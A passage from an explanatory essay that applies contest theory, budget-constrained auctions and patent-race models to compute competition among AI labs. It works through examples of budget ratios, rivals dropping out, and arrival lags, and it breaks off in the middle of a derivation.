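Avni and colleagues consider only plans without randomness, which can leave a gap between what Anna can guarantee and what Ben can prevent. If Ben's budget is either 1 or 2, Anna can secure a third of the stages, but Ben can only hold her to five twelfths. They leave open what the players could achieve by randomizing their bids. They extend the wallet method to all-pay rules, but only for endless contests. An all-pay contest to a fixed number of wins with hidden budgets is probably closer to the labs' situation, but it remains unsolved.

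### When luck helps decide a stage

In research, a company can spend more than its rival and still get the worse result. The model of Klumpp and Konrad allows for this, because spending determines only the odds of winning. In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning a stage equals her share of the two players' total spending on it. If Anna spends 2 and Ben spends 1, Anna has a two-thirds chance of winning.

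The proof that both players should spread their money evenly compares two consecutive stages. Suppose Ben spends 1 in each stage and Anna has a total of 4 to spend across the two.

| Anna's spending | Chance of winning both | Chance of losing both |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 1 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 2, then 2 | 44.4% | 11.1% |

The even split gives her a better chance of winning both stages and a smaller chance of losing both. She can improve any uneven plan in the same way, whatever the score. This works only if the benefit of extra spending shrinks fast enough as spending rises, as it does in most of the formulas economists use.

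When both players spread their budgets evenly across the stages, the ratio of their bids in each stage equals their budget ratio, so Anna's chance of winning is the same in every stage, whoever is ahead. A lead brings her closer to overall victory but doesn't make Ben give up.

The table shows her chance of winning the whole contest under the simplest version of the odds.

| Anna's budget ratio | 1 win needed | 2 wins | 3 wins | 5 wins | 10 wins |
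|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 63% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 81% |
| 2 | 67% | 74% | 79% | 86% | 94% |

No budget ratio guarantees Anna a win here, because Ben can always get lucky. In a contest to three wins, a ratio of 5/3 guarantees her victory under all-pay rules without luck, but gives her only a 72% chance with luck.

A longer contest raises the budget Anna needs to guarantee a win. But when luck affects the outcome, a longer contest favors the richer player, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If Ben has half of Anna's budget, he has a one-third chance of winning a single stage but only about a 6% chance of being the first to win ten stages.

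Klumpp and Konrad also give examples in which a longer contest eventually helps the poorer player. In every stage, each player has a fixed strength equivalent to spending 1, in addition to what they actually spend. If the budgets are 3 and 1, the richer player wins a single-stage contest with a probability of two thirds, but their chance of winning falls toward one half as the number of stages grows, because the money is spread so thinly that the fixed strengths decide almost everything. With budgets of 20 and 5, the richer player's chance peaks at about 87% with 11 stages and then declines.

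Something similar could happen between AI labs if progress depends partly on talent or ideas that extra compute can't replace. Compute would then matter less in a race of many small stages than the table suggests.

### When unspent money keeps its value

*Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) mentions the development of large language models as an application, in which companies divide limited resources among computing power, data and recruitment. In the model, two players bid for several prizes at the same time. Both have firm budgets but, unlike Anna and Ben, they keep the value of whatever they don't spend.

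The paper solves the single-prize game completely. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both players, and Anna has 60 and Ben 40. Anna can secure the prize by bidding 40, since the player with the larger budget wins a tie at that amount. In equilibrium, she bids 40 60% of the time and otherwise picks a random smaller amount. Ben bids nothing 60% of the time and otherwise picks a random amount up to 40. He wins 8% of the time. On average, he breaks even and Anna gains 60.

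She never bids more than 40, so her chance would be the same if she had 600. But the size of the budgets relative to the prize also matters. If both budgets double, to 120 and 80, the ratio stays the same but Ben's chance rises from 8% to 32%. The budget ratio therefore isn't enough to predict the winner when money has other uses, as compute does for an AI lab.

If both players have the same budget and it is less than half of what the prize is worth to either of them, both bid everything. With larger equal budgets, there may be no equilibrium, in which case the theory makes no prediction.

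Having several prizes also changes how the players bid. If each player has a budget of 1 and there are two prizes worth 3 each, then in one equilibrium both players split their whole budget at random between the prizes. With only one such prize, both would bid 1. Liu and colleagues construct equilibria for two and three prizes, though for three they assume that both players value each prize equally.

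The language-model example fits this setup only loosely, because each prize in the contest model has its own winner and value, while a lab needs computing power, data and researchers together to build a single product.

### More than two contestants

With three or more players, the results depend heavily on whether luck is involved. In *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games*, Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2020) model any number of players competing in stages where spending determines the odds. Prizes can differ between stages, and each player tries to win as much total prize value as possible. They find an equilibrium in which each player divides their budget among the stages in proportion to the prizes. If three stages are worth 1, 2 and 3, each player spends a sixth of their budget on the first, a third on the second and half on the last.

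In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning each stage then equals her share of all the players' money. If Anna has 50 and her rivals have 30 and 20, she has a 50% chance of winning each stage. Her chance would be the same against one rival with 50 or ten rivals with 5 each, so a lab in such a contest could compare its compute with its competitors' total.

Anbarci and colleagues don't know whether this is the only equilibrium. The players in their model care about every prize, so someone who has already won more than half of the total keeps competing. The result doesn't cover a race among several players in which only the overall winner gains anything.

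In a contest without luck, how the rivals' money is divided can decide the outcome, as in Avni and Murra's example of a lone player with 3 coins against two partners with 8. They prove that if the players form two opposing sides and the tie rule for each stage ranks the players in a fixed order, one side always has a plan that guarantees a win. They also give an example with a more complicated tie rule, in which four players have one coin each and neither side can be certain of winning.

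If the players instead pursue separate goals, there is always an equilibrium in which no player needs to bid at random. These results apply to the same whole-coin, winner-pays rules, so they don't carry over directly to all-pay contests.

Even in these games, finding out which side wins can be very hard. Avni and Murra show that the problem belongs to a class that no known method solves quickly for large cases, and that it is probably harder than the two-player version. A lab with several serious competitors may therefore be unable to calculate its position exactly, even if it knows every budget.

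## First-price auctions in which bidders exhaust each other's budgets

When only the winner of a stage pays, a player can gain by losing, because the more the rival pays to win, the less he has for later stages. Economists worked out this tactic for auctions in which a seller offers several items, one after another, to bidders with fixed budgets. Each item is a stage, but it is worth something in itself, and the bidders also value any money they keep.

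*Perfect Equilibria in Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions* (Pitchik and Schotter, 1988) studied such auctions in the laboratory. *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders* (Benoît and Krishna, 1999) extended the theory to more than two bidders. In both papers, the bidders know each item's value and one another's budgets.

### Letting the rival win

An example from Pitchik's *Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions with Incomplete Information* (2006) shows how the tactic works. A seller offers an item worth 60 and then an item worth 200. Anna has 130 and Ben has 60, so she can afford to outbid him for both.

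Suppose the bidding for the cheap item has reached 50.

- If Anna wins, she has 80 left and Ben still has 60. She then has to pay 60 for the second item, so she gets items worth 260 for 110 and gains 150.
- If Ben wins, he has only 10 left. Anna then pays 10 for the item worth 200 and gains 190.

Anna prefers to let Ben have the cheap item at any price above 30. Ben is willing to pay more than 30, because Anna will outbid him for the valuable item if he loses the cheap one.

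How much Ben pays depends on the type of auction. Benoît and Krishna study open auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. The richer bidder may keep bidding after she has stopped wanting the item, to use up her rival's money. By their formula, Ben pays his whole 60 and Anna gets the valuable item for nothing. In a sealed first-price auction, a bid of 50 from Anna would be a bluff, which she would regret if Ben let her win. If we rule out such bluffs, Ben pays about 30 for the cheap item, and Anna pays about 30, the amount he has left, for the valuable one.

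In both cases the seller gets only 60. If the seller offers the valuable item first, Anna wins both items at 60 each, and the seller gets 120. Benoît and Krishna prove that with two items in open auctions, a seller never earns less by offering the more valuable one first. This rule can fail with three items. In one of their examples, with items worth 45, 42 and 18, the seller earns 18 by offering them in that order and 22 by leaving the most valuable until last.

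The tactic can benefit the richer bidder even if she could buy everything at full value. In another of their examples, the items are worth 50 and 40. Anna has 100, Ben has 80 and a third bidder has 20. If Anna buys the first item for 50, she and Ben can both still pay 40 for the second, so competition drives its price up to 40 and she gains nothing. If she lets Ben have the first item for just under 50, he has about 30 left, so she can buy the second for about 30 and gain about 10.

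Draining Ben's budget below 20 doesn't help Anna, because the third bidder will push the price of the second item up to 20 anyway.

Companies have used bids to exhaust their rivals' budgets. Benoît and Krishna cite a 1997 account by Salant of how the telephone company GTE bid for American radio licenses. GTE's team studied its rivals' budgets before the auction, and Salant describes the advantage of bidding on less important licenses to "make rivals spend more on some markets". Zhou and Lukose suggest in a 2007 study that bidders for advertisements beside search results try to exhaust competitors' budgets and then buy with less competition.

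### The laboratory test

Pitchik and Schotter had people bid for two items in sequence, with fixed budgets that both bidders knew. They compared first-price auctions with second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the loser's bid, and varied the order of sale.

They wanted to know whether trembling-hand perfect equilibria predict the prices. An auction can have several equilibria, and some are implausible. For example, Ben might bid more than an item is worth to him because he is certain that Anna will bid higher. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium excludes this by requiring each player's plan to remain the best one even if the other occasionally makes a mistake.

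Pitchik and Schotter found that budgets affected how people bid and that this equilibrium generally predicted prices well. The second item tended to sell for less than the first. When both bidders had the same budget, the seller earned more by offering the more valuable item first.

Outside a laboratory, bidders rarely know each other's budgets exactly. Pitchik (2008) extended the theory to two bidders who lack this information. This version can have several equilibria, which differ in who wins and what the seller earns, so it predicts less. The order of sale still affects the prices.

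### Two identical items

Until 2012, exact results for this kind of auction covered only two items. Huang, Devanur and Malec (2012), in *Sequential Auctions of Identical Items with Budget-Constrained Bidders*, solved the game for two bidders and any number of identical items sold in sealed first-price auctions.

They assume that each item is worth far more than either budget, so a bidder prefers an extra item to any saving. If the number of items is the same, the bidder prefers to have more money left. This puts their model between models where money keeps its full value and the contests of Cheng and colleagues, where leftover money is worthless.

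Suppose there are two items, Ben has 100 and Anna has more than 100.

| Anna's budget | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 150 | Ben wins, pays 50 | Anna wins, pays 50 |
| 150 to 200 | Ben wins, pays Anna's budget minus 100 | Anna wins, pays 200 minus her budget |
| Above 200 | Anna wins, pays 100 | Anna wins, pays 100 |

With less than 200, Anna can win only one item if Ben bids sensibly. If she took the first, Ben would take the second, so she wants whichever she can get more cheaply. Her threat to win the first item makes Ben buy it, and he pays just enough that she no longer wants to outbid him.

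If Anna has 180, she can threaten to take both items. If Ben let her win the first for slightly less than 80, she would have slightly more than 100 left and could outbid him for the second too. He therefore pays 80 for the first item, which leaves him with 20, and Anna gets the second for 20.

If Anna has 120, she can't afford both items, but she can threaten to make Ben's item more expensive. If she wins the first for 50, she has 70 left, so Ben has to pay 70 for the second. He would rather pay 50 for the first. At that price, Anna ends up with one item and 70 in cash whichever item she wins. Her threat isn't believable above 50, because she would do better to let Ben win the first item. At 60, for example, winning it would leave her with 60, but if Ben won it, he would have only 40 left, and she could buy the second for 40 and keep 80.

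Ben always pays the higher of the two prices that these threats can support. When Anna's budget is between 150 and 200, each extra unit raises Ben's price by one and lowers hers by one, although they still win one item each. With a budget of 199, she gets one item for 1, while with 201 she gets both but pays 200 in total.

### A third item and many more

With three items, Anna wins two if her budget is between one and three times Ben's. The prices and the order of the wins change several times within that range. The table gives one example from each case that Huang and colleagues found, again with a budget of 100 for Ben.

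| Anna's budget | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Anna, 45 | Anna, 35 | Ben, 30 |
| 116 | Anna, 42 | Anna, 37 | Ben, 37 |
| 135 | Anna, 45 | Anna, 45 | Ben, 45 |
| 180 | Ben, 50 | Anna, 50 | Anna, 50 |
| 240 | Ben, 60 | Anna, 40 | Anna, 40 |
| 280 | Ben, 80 | Anna, 20 | Anna, 20 |
| 310 | Anna, 100 | Anna, 100 | Anna, 100 |

When the budgets are close, the poorer bidder makes the richer one spend most of her budget. Suppose Anna has 110 and Ben has 100. If she lets him win the first of the three items for less than 45, he still has more than half as much money as she does, which is enough to win one of the other two. He would then end up with two items and she with one, so she has to pay 45 for the first item herself. After buying her second item, she has only 30 left, and Ben gets the last item for that amount. With a budget of 101, she would pay 98 for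 her two items and Ben would pay 3 for his.

When Anna has 240, the price of the first item depends on how the other two would sell. If she won the first for 60, she would have 180 against Ben's 100. As in the two-item example, Ben would then pay 80 for the next item and Anna 20 for the last, leaving her with two items and 160 in cash. If Ben won the first item for 60 instead, he would have 40 left, and Anna would pay 40 for each of the others, so she would again finish with two items and 160. At any price above 60 she would rather lose the first item, so 60 is the most she can make Ben pay.

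Huang and colleagues prove that, as in these examples, prices never rise from one item to the next and one bidder wins all of their items before the other wins any, however many items are sold. The falling prices match what Pitchik and Schotter saw in the laboratory. Other economists had explained such falls by bidders' dislike of risk or by uncertainty about how many items the seller has, but Huang and colleagues show that fixed budgets alone can cause them.

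The number of items each bidder wins depends on the first-price guarantee thresholds. Anna wins at least m of n items when her budget ratio is above m/(n − m + 1), the same threshold as for winning m stages out of n.

For example, with nine items and a ratio of 1.6, Anna wins six and Ben wins three. She wins her six first, because her ratio is only slightly above the 1.5 needed for a sixth item. Once her ratio passes 1.75, she can force Ben to buy his three first. She needs a ratio above 2.33 to win a seventh.

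These ratios depend on the auction format. Huang and colleagues compare their auction with a clinching auction, in which a rising price determines when each bidder secures an item. When two bidders value the items above their budgets, the richer one gets the next item for the poorer one's budget divided by the number of items left. For three items, Anna would pay a third of Ben's budget, then half of it, then all of it. She could win all three with about 1.83 times his budget, instead of the more than 3 times she would need in their auction.

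### What the ratio decides

With nine items and a ratio of 1.6, the thresholds guarantee Anna six items and Ben three. That accounts for all nine, so neither can get more than their guarantee if the other plays well. Under all-pay rules, the same ratio guarantees Anna four stages and Ben none, which leaves five that either could win.

When the items are identical and worth much more than money, budget exhaustion therefore changes the prices and the order of the wins, but not how many items each bidder gets. It can change who gets which items when money matters more or the items have different values. In Pitchik's example, Anna has about 2.17 times Ben's budget, and she needs only 2 times his budget to be sure of winning both items, but she still prefers to let him have the cheap one.

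So if a poorer lab wins something valuable, its richer rival may still have been able to afford it. The tactic works only if the cheap item is worth having on its own. In a race with a single final prize, Ben would have no reason to pay for an early stage unless it helped him win.

A bidder may gain from having less money. Benoît and Krishna let two bidders, Anna and Ben, choose their budgets before an auction of two items worth 10 and 6. If both bring at least 16, they bid each item up to its full value, and neither gains anything. But it is also an equilibrium for Anna to bring 11 and Ben to bring 5. Ben then buys the first item for 5, and Anna gets the second for free.

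With a budget of only 5, Ben gives Anna a reason to let him win the first item. She could buy both items for 5 each, but she would gain 6, the same as from taking only the second. Benoît and Krishna prove that with two bidders and two items, as long as owning both brings no large bonus, at least one bidder always chooses a budget smaller than the value of the more valuable item. This holds even if the bidders can obtain more money during the auction at a small cost. Klumpp and Konrad, by contrast, found that evenly matched players may spend heavily to build up their budgets.

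### Chips, memory and researchers

In AI development, the items could be chips, data-center capacity, electricity or researchers. A lab would be using the tactic if it bid for one of these mainly to make a rival pay more.

Demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so buyers compete for them. The rent for an H100 under a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in 华尔街见闻's *硅谷AI现状* ("The state of AI in Silicon Valley"). Some cloud companies have begun to ask start-ups to sign contracts for several years and pay up to 30% of the price in advance. Companies that resell rented computing capacity are also finding it harder to get, and some have started to buy their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly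 Buying Their Own Chips*.

A lab that buys chips because it needs them raises its rivals' costs just as much as a lab that buys them to cause harm, so we can't tell from high prices why anyone is bidding.

The market for memory chips shows how one large buyer might affect everyone else. OpenAI reportedly reached agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, about 40% of world output, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called these "initial deals" for the amount OpenAI's Stargate data-center project would need by 2029. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* reports that the agreements were letters of intent that didn't oblige OpenAI to buy anything, and that contract prices for memory jumped afterward.

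In the auction models, Anna can raise the price only by bidding an amount she may have to pay. A letter of intent might raise prices without that risk. But an effect on prices isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted to weaken its rivals, and the shortage has a simpler explanation. CSIS attributes it to rapidly growing demand from data centers and the difficulty of expanding supply, since a new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start operating.

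Labs also obtain compute from their rivals. The Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo et al., 2026) reports that Elon Musk's companies and Dario Amodei's Anthropic worked together to secure computing power. According to 华尔街见闻, Meta had turned down a request from Anthropic. Musk's SpaceX then agreed in May 2026 to supply Anthropic with more than 300 megawatts of capacity, including about 220,000 Nvidia chips.

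In the auctions of Huang and colleagues, the winner pays a seller who isn't competing. Anthropic pays rent to a company that has its own AI lab, so the money moves from one competitor's budget to another's. This arrangement is closer to the bidding games of Lazarus and colleagues, in which the higher bidder pays the lower one. Meta's refusal doesn't fit the tactic of exhausting a rival's budget either, because the rival has to win the item and overpay.

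Bidders in these models keep every item they win, but a researcher hired by an AI lab can leave. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, as Clark and colleagues report. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had moved some of its computing power to another project, and soon afterward he joined OpenAI.

Making a rival overpay also works only while the rival has few other places to buy. In late November 2026, compute seemed to be getting easier to rent. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic was returning chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by more than a quarter.

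## Races in which a lead makes the rival give up

So far Anna and Ben have mostly had fixed budgets. Suppose instead that they can spend as much as they like and keep whatever they don't spend. In the 1980s, economists who studied patent races found that even a small lead in such races can make the follower give up, because the remaining chance of winning isn't worth the cost.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players racing to a finishing line for a prize that only one can win. The winner often behaves exactly as if there were no rival, and competition affects the winner's behavior only in the first stage, if at all. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) explains that the lead a player needs to make the rival give up depends on the distance to the finish, how much each player values the prize, how patient each is and how much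 each must spend to make progress.

### A short race solved backward

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race that we can solve numerically. Suppose two companies are competing for a patent worth 100. In each period, a company can stand still for free, advance one step for 5 or advance two for 15. The first to reach the finish gets the patent. If both reach it in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Each company knows where the other was at the end of the last period but can't see its current move.

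| Steps Anna needs | Steps Ben needs | Anna's move | Ben's move | Anna's expected gain | Ben's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Two steps | Two steps | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 2 | One step (30%) or two (70%) | None (80%) or two steps (20%) | 85 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | One step | None | 85 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | Two steps | Two steps | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | One step | None | 80 | 0 |

When both companies need one more step, a company that took only one step would lose to a rival that took two. Each therefore pays 15 for a 50% chance of winning 100.

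If Ben needs two steps and Anna one, he can catch her only by taking two while she takes one. If Anna were certain he would try, she would take two steps and he would lose his 15. If she were certain he wouldn't, she would take one to save money, which would give him a chance to catch her. So both choose at random, and Anna takes two steps just often enough that Ben gains nothing on average by trying.

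Now suppose Anna needs three steps and Ben needs five. At best, Ben can take two steps while Anna takes one. He would then have spent 15 and still be one step behind, a position worth nothing to him. He therefore gives up, and Anna finishes at the cheapest pace.

A lead of two steps therefore makes the rival give up. When Anna and Ben both need four steps to finish, each spends 30. When Anna needs four and Ben needs six, Anna spends 20 and Ben spends nothing.

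Making the patent more valuable doesn't keep Ben in the race, because it gives Anna an equally strong reason to defend her lead. If the patent is worth 1,000, Ben still gives up when he is two steps behind. When Anna needs one step and he needs two, she takes two steps 97% of the time, and he tries to catch her 2% of the time, down from 20% with the less valuable patent. Fudenberg and colleagues write that a larger reward makes the follower try harder, but their own formula for the follower's chance of dropping out implies the opposite at any given position. A larger reward does make tied companies run at full speed over a longer distance.

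### Luck and secrecy

To keep competing, a follower needs some prospect of becoming the favorite, not just a chance of getting lucky. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a company's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, and two companies that both stay to the end lose money on average. The company that started earlier always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where it expects to profit from staying in even against a rival. The other company foresees this and never starts, although it might have made the discovery first by luck.

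In a race with two discoveries, if the less experienced company is lucky and makes the first, it takes the lead, and its rival may drop out. Both companies may therefore work on the first discovery even though there is room for only one of them in the end.

Secrecy has a similar effect. In the race with steps, Ben can sometimes catch up with Anna because she can't see his current move. If the companies observed each other twice as often, Ben would compete only when he was within half a step of her. If they could observe each other continuously, any lead would end the race. AI labs that hide their progress may therefore keep their rivals in the race longer.

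*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) divides the older models into those where the follower drops out at once and those where the follower keeps going but tends to fall further behind. It places Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, in which luck affects every stage, in the second group. In its own model, players can also make risky moves, and a follower who isn't far behind stays in and gambles.

Vickers found that discouragement is less abrupt in a contest won by the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead. Both players always make some effort, but they compete hard only when they are close. Once one is ahead, both slow down and the leader very probably wins.

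### The value of continuing

*Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006; journal version 2009) applies the same reasoning to all-pay stages. Suppose the first player to win two stages gets a prize worth 100 to either player, and neither has a spending limit.

When the players have one win each, both bid a random amount between 0 and 100. Each bids 50 on average and has an even chance of winning 100, so neither expects to gain anything.

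This makes the second stage one-sided. If Anna won the first stage, winning the second gets her 100, while losing it takes her to a deciding stage that is worth nothing to either player. She therefore has 100 at stake, while Ben has no reason to bid because winning would only take him to the deciding stage. He bids zero, and Anna wins with a bid close to zero. Both players foresee this, so they bid in the first stage as if it were the whole contest.

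A player's stake in a stage is the value of their position after winning it minus the value after losing it, plus any prize for the stage. The player with the smaller stake wins the stage with a probability equal to half the ratio of their stake to their rival's.

Now suppose the prize is worth 100 to Anna and only 80 to Ben. The effect is the same if both value it at 100 but Ben has to spend 1.25 to match each 1 that Anna spends. In a single stage, Ben wins 40% of the time. In a contest to two wins, he has only 60 at stake in the first stage, because Anna would keep competing if he won it. Anna has the full 100 at stake, because Ben would give up if she won. So Ben wins the first stage 30% of the time and the contest 28% of the time. The formulas give the following chances for longer contests.

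| Wins needed | Ben's chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 5 | 0% |

In a contest won by the first player to reach five wins, Ben gives up before the first stage. If he won that stage, he and Anna would have equal stakes in the second, and he would spend as much fighting for it as he could hope to gain.

This is the best case for the view that position and stakes decide a race. Ben would bid nothing even with ten times Anna's budget, as long as she could afford the later stages. A modest difference in costs or in the value of the prize decides the contest, and the budget ratio does not help predict the winner.

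A contest can still be expensive even if players are willing to give up early. Players can't recover what they have already spent, so it doesn't affect how much they are willing to spend to win from their current position. If they value the prize almost equally, a contest to three wins can swing back and forth until one player has spent nearly three times what the prize is worth. This is very unlikely, and on average the two players together spend no more than the prize is worth to the player who values it more.

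### Prizes for single stages

A stage can also carry its own prize, which gives even a player far behind a reason to bid. Konrad and Kovenock give the example of a research result that lowers a company's costs of making other products. If the final prize is worth 100 to both players and each stage is worth 10, a player with little chance of winning the 100 can still bid for the 10.

| Score | Both players' bids, on average | Trailing player's chance of winning the stage |
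|---|---|---|
| Level | 110 | 50% |
| One win behind | 5.5 | 4.5% |
| Two or more wins behind | 10 | 50% |

If Ben is one win behind, he has only the stage prize of 10 at stake, while Anna has 110 at stake because losing the stage would erase her lead. If he is two or more wins behind, Anna can lose one stage without putting the final prize at risk, so both have 10 at stake and an even chance of winning the stage.

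Konrad and Kovenock conclude that a player far behind can catch up with "a considerable probability". Stage prizes keep the weaker player spending, but they raise that player's chance of winning the final prize much less. If Ben is two wins behind in a contest to three, he has to win three stages in a row, with chances of 50%, 4.5% and 50%, so he wins the contest about 1% of the time. Even if each stage prize were as large as the final prize, he would win only about 6% of the time.

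The stage prizes in this example are added to the final prize. Sela and Tsahi (2020), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions*, studied stage prizes that are taken out of the final prize instead. Dividing a fixed sum among the stages doesn't change the total that equal players bid on average, but if the players are unequal, moving some of the money to the first stage, the second stage or both can raise the total, because it encourages the weaker player to keep competing.

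### How people behave in experiments

People give up less readily in the laboratory than these models predict. In *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, Zou and Cai had 120 people at Virginia Tech compete in groups of three or six. The first to win two stages got a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10. Each person played 12 contests with all-pay stages and 12 in which spending determined only the odds of winning a stage. The table shows average bids in the all-pay contests with three players.

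| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 334 | 230 |
| Stage two, winner of stage one | 1 | 344 |
| Stage two, the other players | 0 | 254 |
| Stage three, players without a win | 0 | 159 |

In theory, the winner of the first stage should also win the second because nobody else bids, but only 46% of the contests ended after two stages. The average player lost 382 tokens per contest, so the three players together bid more than twice the value of the prize.

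Zou and Cai also summarize earlier two-player experiments, including Zizzo's 2002 race to ten wins, in which spending determined the odds. Leaders didn't bid significantly more than followers, and a wider gap didn't necessarily make followers drop out.

Mago and Sheremeta ran two experiments with best-of-three contests, one with all-pay stages and one in which spending determined the odds of winning each stage. The winner of the first stage won the contest 75% of the time in one experiment and 80% in the other. Theory predicts 100% for the all-pay version, while deciding every stage by coin toss would produce 75%. There was some sign that losing the first stage discouraged players, since 62% and 64% of the contests ended after two stages, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

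Gelder and Kovenock (2017) ran an experiment on how spending escalates in an all-pay contest to four wins with a penalty for the loser. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that people in a simulated patent race made the most effort when they were level, as the theory predicts.

In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) tested a two-stage contest in which the player with the higher total bid across both stages wins. Each of 180 students played 20 games for a prize of 20 dirhams, with 40 dirhams to spend per game. In theory, the two players' bids should add up to the value of the prize on average, but the students bid 7–9% more.

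In some games, the players saw each other's exact first bids. For these games, we can use the researchers' regression estimates to compare second bids, in dirhams, with the theory's predictions.

| First bids | Second bid by | Predicted average | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna 10, Ben 0 | Ben | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Anna 15, Ben 5 | Ben | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| Anna 10, Ben 0 | Anna | 2.5 | 8 |

Ben is 10 behind in all three rows. If he has spent nothing, he bids about as much as the theory predicts. If he has already spent 5, he bids more. Goel and colleagues interpret this kind of behavior as the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to keep investing because of money one has already spent and can't recover. Anna departs even further from the theory, bidding about three times the predicted amount to protect her lead.

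These experiments are a reason to doubt that a rival will quit as soon as it falls behind, although students playing for a few dollars may not be a good guide to how company directors behave when spending billions.

### Stakes against budgets

Nobody gives up in the contests of Cheng and colleagues, where leftover money is worthless. They make that assumption partly because the prize may be much larger than the spending. But a large prize doesn't keep a follower in the race if the leader can spend without limit. In Konrad and Kovenock's contest between equal players, Ben gives up after losing one stage whether the prize is worth 100 or 100 billion. A larger prize raises what he would pay to catch up, but it raises what Anna would pay to stop him by just as much. Ben would have a chance if Anna's spending were limited.

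In the race with steps, a limit on the leader's budget can change who wins. Anna needs three steps and Ben five, and Ben gives up if Anna can spend freely. If she has only 15 left, however, she can afford only three single steps, which take three periods. Ben takes two steps in each of those periods, ends one step ahead of her and wins a patent worth 100 after spending 45. If Anna had 20, she could take one step and then two, and finish before he could catch her.

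Position and stakes decide the race when both players can afford all the spending that the prize would justify, but budgets decide it when the prize would justify far more than either can afford. Liu and colleagues' auction, where doubling both budgets changed the odds, falls between these cases.

The guarantee threshold applies whether or not the rival gives up, but reaching it may require spending more than the prize is worth. In the first-to-three contest, Anna needs 500 to guarantee a win against Ben's 300. If winning is worth only 400 to her, she may not want to spend the 500 even if she has it.

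Unlike companies in a classic patent race, AI labs can sell what they have before the race is over. A better model can attract customers, and the extra income a lab earns from having the best model instead of the second-best works like a stage prize. If a lab would earn 10 with the best model and 7 with the second-best, its stage prize is 3, because it gets the other 7 even if it loses the stage.

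Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, build this kind of income into a model of two AI companies. The race has no finishing line, and each company earns profits throughout that rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The model assumes that an advance raises a company's profits by at least as large a percentage when its rival is more advanced, which is roughly the opposite of discouragement. A company may still stop because further progress risks a disaster that would wipe out both companies' profits. However, the two companies advance at the same speed, so the model doesn't show what a lab with less compute would do.

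Cheng and colleagues assume that a lab will keep competing after it falls behind and that it will spend everything it has. Interim revenue makes the first part more plausible but doesn't support the second, because a lab that stays in the race for the revenue from its customers has a reason to spend only as much on research as the extra revenue justifies.

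## Compute as the speed of progress toward a milestone

In every contest so far, Ben loses any stage that Anna wins, but research doesn't have to work that way. If one lab trains a model that can do a software engineer's job, another lab can still train its own a few months later. Both labs can pass every stage, and compute determines how soon each one does.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the usual reason for expecting compute to determine the speed of progress, which is that more compute lets a lab have more AI researchers at work and run more experiments in parallel.

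If both labs start level, have equally good methods and don't depend on luck, the one with more research compute reaches the milestone first. Suppose Anna has 100 units of research compute and Ben has 95. On this view, nothing Ben does slows Anna down, so she needs only slightly more compute than he has to finish first, however long the race is. In an all-pay contest to three wins with the same budgets, by contrast, neither could guarantee a win, and Ben could improve his odds by bidding unpredictably.

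With the numbers below, however, Ben arrives only about nine days after her. It is therefore more useful to ask how large a lag a given compute ratio produces, where the lag is the time between one lab reaching a capability and another reaching it.

### From compute to an arrival date

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) derives a formula for the arrival date of a milestone, the point at which AI systems surpass human scientists in every field. The race begins when AI systems can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends at the milestone, which the leader reaches in 18 months.

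Several other inputs affect the lag. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. The pace of progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power of 0.5 (the research elasticity), so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Better models also speed up research, making progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same compute.

Gan's example is a lab that halves the share of its compute going to capability research. The formula depends only on the amount of research compute, so it also applies to a rival that has half as much, as long as both labs start together and their compute grows at the same rate. Let c be the follower's research compute as a fraction of the leader's.

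1. At any moment, the pace of progress equals the productivity of research at the current level of capability times the square root of research compute. Dividing by productivity leaves a quantity that depends only on compute, which we can call research effort. Reaching the milestone takes the same total effort from both labs.
2. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every 12. By month T, the leader's total effort is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1, and the follower's to √c × (2^(T/12) − 1).
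3. The leader finishes in month 18, when its total is 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83. The follower finishes when its own total reaches the same figure:

√c × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83

Solving for T gives

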